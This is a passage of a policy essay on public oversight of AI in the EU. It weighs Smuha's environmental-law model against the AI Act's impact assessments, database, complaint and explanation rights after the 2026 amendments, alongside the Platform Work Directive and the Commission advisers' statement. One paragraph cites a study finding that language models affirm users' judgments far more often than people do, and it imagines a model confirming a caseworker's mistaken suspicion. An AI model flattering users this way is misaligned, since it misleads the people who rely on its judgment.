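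A welfare agency that follows this sentence must give inspectors access to the records of any benefits tool it buys. But the sentence gives no authority a new mandate, so nobody has to examine a tool's effects on equality or elections unless a law already requires it. The sentence also leaves out parliaments, journalists, researchers and claimants' organisations. UNESCO's Recommendation calls for "inclusive public oversight", but does not specify who should carry it out.

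### The model in environmental law

Individuals often cannot or will not challenge the harm that AI does to society, so Smuha draws on EU environmental law for examples of remedies that do not depend on them. Pollution may take years to show, a single discharge may do little damage, and people downstream may not know about it or may each lose too little to sue. Lawmakers therefore came to treat a clean environment as an interest of society, and tried to prevent damage as well as compensate for it.

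Smuha takes three mechanisms from this field:

1. Public oversight: authorities enforce common standards, and nobody may go ahead with a project likely to have significant environmental effects until there has been an assessment of them. Members of the public can comment even if the project would not harm them.
2. Public monitoring: the European Environment Agency collects independent information about the environment for policymakers and everyone else.
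3. Procedural rights: people can obtain information, take part in decisions and go to court without proving that they have suffered harm.

The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and authorities must also publish such information without being asked. When they decide on plans and projects, they have to let the public comment, take the comments into account and give reasons for their decision. If an authority violates these rights or other environmental law, members of the public can challenge its decision in court.

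Smuha describes this last right as open to all members of society. The treaty is somewhat narrower, since states may require a person to have a "sufficient interest" in the decision. But environmental organisations that meet national conditions automatically count as having one, so they can sue over a river even if none of their members lives near it.

Each right makes the others more useful. Residents cannot comment on a plan they have never heard of, and an authority has more reason to read their comments if a court can annul its decision.

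### The welfare agency before, during and after deployment

Under Smuha's proposal, the welfare agency would have to assess the benefits tool's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying it, and publish the assessment for comment. A farm workers' union might point out that its members earn most of their income in three summer months, so the tool could overestimate their yearly income. The agency would then have to explain publicly what it had decided and why.

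Well-organised interests can capture such a procedure. Suppose the agency receives 400 comments, and 340 of them repeat a text supplied by a software industry association. The agency could count the comments and announce that 85% of respondents support the tool. It would learn more by answering each distinct argument once, however many people sent it, and by paying claimants' organisations for their time.

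The agency could reply to every comment and change nothing, because the public would have a right to participate but not to veto the decision. In Smuha's model, a court would examine whether the agency had carried out the assessment, consulted the public and obeyed the law, but not whether the tool was a good idea. The public would at least have a written justification that a member of parliament or a journalist could later compare with the results.

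Critics say the EU itself neglected participation when it amended the AI Act through the 2026 Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, says the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry, held no public-interest consultation, and did not properly use the advisory forum that the Act provides for. *AI Omnibus*, published by ECNL, one of the nine, calls the process "a blow to democratic lawmaking". The nine organisations opposed the amendment itself, so they were not neutral about the procedure. The EU adopted the amendment in July, a month after their joint paper.

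While the tool is in use, an independent body would collect figures from the agency and many other organisations. It would be most useful for finding harms that no single operator can see. When five employers use the same screening tool, each employer's rejection rate looks normal, but a body with all five lists would find the people whom every employer had rejected. It would need legal power to demand those lists and would have to protect trade secrets and the applicants' privacy.

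Abstract goods such as the rule of law are harder to monitor than pollution because no instrument measures them. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests breaking such goods into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. At the welfare agency, the parts could include how often an official can explain why a payment was stopped, how many appeals succeed, and whether the same facts lead to the same result in every region.

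Even these figures need interpretation. If the share of successful appeals fell from 30% to 15%, the tool might have improved, or claimants with good cases might have stopped appealing because a free legal advice centre had closed. The agency could also improve a published figure without improving its decisions. The monitoring body would therefore need several measures and the freedom to change them.

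The procedural rights would matter most after something has gone wrong. Smuha wants people to be able to obtain information about a public authority's AI system even if a private company supplied it, and wants at least the results of independent audits to be public. A claimants' association could then find a rounding error of 3 euros a month in an audit report and take the agency to court for failing to meet the legal standard of accuracy, even if no claimant had lost enough to sue alone.

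### What EU law provides after the 2026 amendments

Smuha found that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave public authorities real powers but society no role. The final Act goes further. The table compares four of its provisions with the Platform Work Directive. The provisions are given as they stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act.

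| Provision | Closest mechanism | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public oversight | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before first use | No right for the public to comment |
| AI Act, Article 49 | Right to information | Registration of high-risk systems in an EU database | Private deployers need not register their use |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Access to justice | Anyone can complain to an authority | No express right to a decision |
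| AI Act, Article 86 | None, because it is an individual right | An explanation for a person whom a decision affects | Nobody else can request it |
| Platform Work Directive | Public oversight and participation | Regular evaluations involving workers' representatives | Covers only work through digital platforms |

None of these provisions creates an equivalent of the European Environment Agency. The Commission must review the Act periodically and report by August 2029 on whether the EU needs an agency to enforce it. Those reviews cover how well the law works, which is narrower than monitoring AI's effects on equality or the rule of law.

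#### The impact assessment and its cost

Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to rate borrowers or to price life and health insurance. A welfare agency, for example, would have to describe how, when and how often it will use an AI tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if harm occurs. The agency would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not have to wait for approval.

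Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a public authority also puts a summary of its findings in the EU database. The Act's introduction suggests involving affected groups in the assessment, but Article 27 does not require it. The public may therefore learn of the authority's findings only when it can no longer influence the decision. The assessment covers fundamental rights, but Article 27 does not mention democracy or the rule of law. Private employers that use a hiring tool usually do not have to carry out an assessment.

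The 2026 amendment lets a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where that assessment already meets a duty under Article 27. EDRi accepts that this can avoid duplication but fears that some deployers will skip the wider assessment. Data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security, but a tool that stores data securely can still wrongly stop a person's payments.

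The burden is heaviest for small deployers. If an assessment takes 200 hours, that is six seconds per claim for the welfare agency, with its 120,000 claims a year, but five minutes per claim for a town with 2,400. Article 27 allows deployers to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a questionnaire to simplify the work. Several towns could therefore share most of an assessment, although each would still need to check for local differences, such as a large number of seasonal workers.

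The amendment also extends some of the relief for small businesses, such as simpler technical documentation, to companies with up to about 750 employees. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor measure of the risk its system creates. That objection is convincing for safeguards but weaker for paperwork. Helping companies carry out an assessment would protect people better than exempting them from it.

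#### The database, complaints and explanations

Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so the public learns less about these systems, which include some with the most serious consequences.

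A provider must register a system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list, even if it decides that the system is not high-risk. The Commission had proposed to drop this duty. According to EDRi, the provider no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system. The database also would not show that five private employers use the same tool, because only the provider has to register.

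Article 85 comes closer to the Aarhus model. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, even if they have not suffered harm. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle complainants to a decision, or to court review if the authority does nothing. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, people who complain about the use of their own data can sue an authority that ignores them.

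Article 86, by contrast, helps only people who consider that a decision about them harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also have relied on a high-risk system and had legal or similarly significant effects on them. A claimant could learn what role the tool played and the main elements of the decision. She might then discover the misread bonus in her own file, but a claimants' association could not use Article 86 to find out how many other files contained the same error.

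Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 but are of limited use so far. Most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so there are fewer infringements to complain about. The right to an explanation depends on a classification that takes effect only in December 2027, when the impact assessment also becomes compulsory.

Consumer organisations can also act against companies under a 2020 EU directive on representative actions, which includes the AI Act in its list of laws they can enforce. They can seek an order to stop an infringement without proving that any consumer lost money. They could use the directive against a lender over its scoring tool, but probably not against a public welfare agency, because the directive covers traders.

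#### Authorities and their expertise

A complaint under Article 85 requires an infringement, but a system can harm society without breaking any rule. Article 82 partly covers this case. If an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection", it must require the operator to remove the risk. These grounds are broader than those for the overseer's duty in Article 14. However, the evaluation that leads to this finding begins with a suspected risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so harm to democracy alone might never trigger it.

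Authorities need staff who can use these powers. Smuha warned in 2021 that national authorities might lack resources, as many data protection authorities did. An inspector experienced in testing toys may not know how to look for regional bias in a benefits tool. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can share expertise with the market surveillance authority by asking it to organise technical tests. Since the 2026 amendment, these bodies also have to request documents through that authority. This could spare them from pursuing companies themselves, but an overworked market surveillance authority could delay their investigations.

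The Act also has a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to risks from general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It adds expertise at EU level, but its alerts concern general-purpose models, so a town's benefits office would still depend on its national authority.

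#### Platform workers and their representatives

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through software, such as food delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

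The platform must also have enough overseers with the training and authority to override decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The AI Act also requires overseers to have training and authority, but it does not protect them, such as caseworkers, from being dismissed or disciplined for overriding decisions.

Workers' representatives can notice patterns that no single courier would see, such as lower pay for people who refuse late shifts. They may bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate, but smaller platforms do not. Customers and residents have no part in the evaluation. The AI Act requires much less of other employers, who must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

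### The people around the overseer

Outside bodies depend on people inside the organisation to notice and report problems. Banks argues that this ability comes from relationships, and rejects the view that overseers have a fixed body of expertise which they apply to a machine. She draws on Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction with others. On this account, an overseer's relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by decisions all matter.

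AI may weaken the relationships between colleagues. A caseworker who sees a precise risk score or a fluent explanation has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that agreed with them. If a caseworker asks such a model whether a payslip looks suspicious, it may confirm her suspicion, when a colleague would have told her about the yearly bonus that explains it.

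Developers should study how professionals work together, not just interview a few experts. Professionals can help them select data, design monitoring and find faults between connected systems. At the welfare agency, the software company's engineers might spend a week with caseworkers and learn that staff routinely phone employers about odd payslips, a step missing from the written procedures.

The essay draws on sociology and does not test whether agencies with closer relationships make fewer harmful decisions. It is also in tension with Laux's "institutionalised distrust", under which overseers would rotate. The two are easier to reconcile if the essay's argument applies to caseworkers, who need lasting contact with colleagues, engineers and claimants, and Laux's applies to auditors and authorities, who need distance from all of them. EU whistleblower protections link the two groups, because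 they also cover people who report infringements of the AI Act.

### What the Commission's advisers recommended

Two groups that advise the European Commission, one made up of its chief scientific advisers and the other concerned with ethics, issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice for AI, and make four recommendations:

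- Keep existing rules strong and enforce them.
- Match the pace of development and deployment to the danger. Low-risk uses can advance faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
- Build Europe's capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it.
- Build a safety system that keeps learning, with continuous monitoring, independent evaluations and reports of incidents and near misses.

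The advice is not binding. The first recommendation came four months after the EU had postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The third addresses the authorities' lack of expertise. The fourth resembles Smuha's monitoring body, but incident reports reveal sudden failures better than a gradual loss of public accountability. None of the four recommendations gives the public a right to comment on a system or challenge it in court.

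The advisers also want to safeguard "human agency", and DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency they mean. DG Humana is a Texas non-profit, though its name resembles that of a Commission department. The paper describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. The applicants have no effective way to speak to her.

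The statement's abstract leaves the question open. It lists human agency alongside fundamental rights and democratic accountability, which suggests that the term covers more than the clerk's power to override a ranking. The advisers also worry that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming dependent on AI, and their call for independent evaluation concerns Europe's ability to decide for itself. But even if Europe could test every model without outside help, that alone would not give the housing applicant more control over her case. She needs to know why the tool ranked her where it did and to reach someone with the time and authority to change the ranking.
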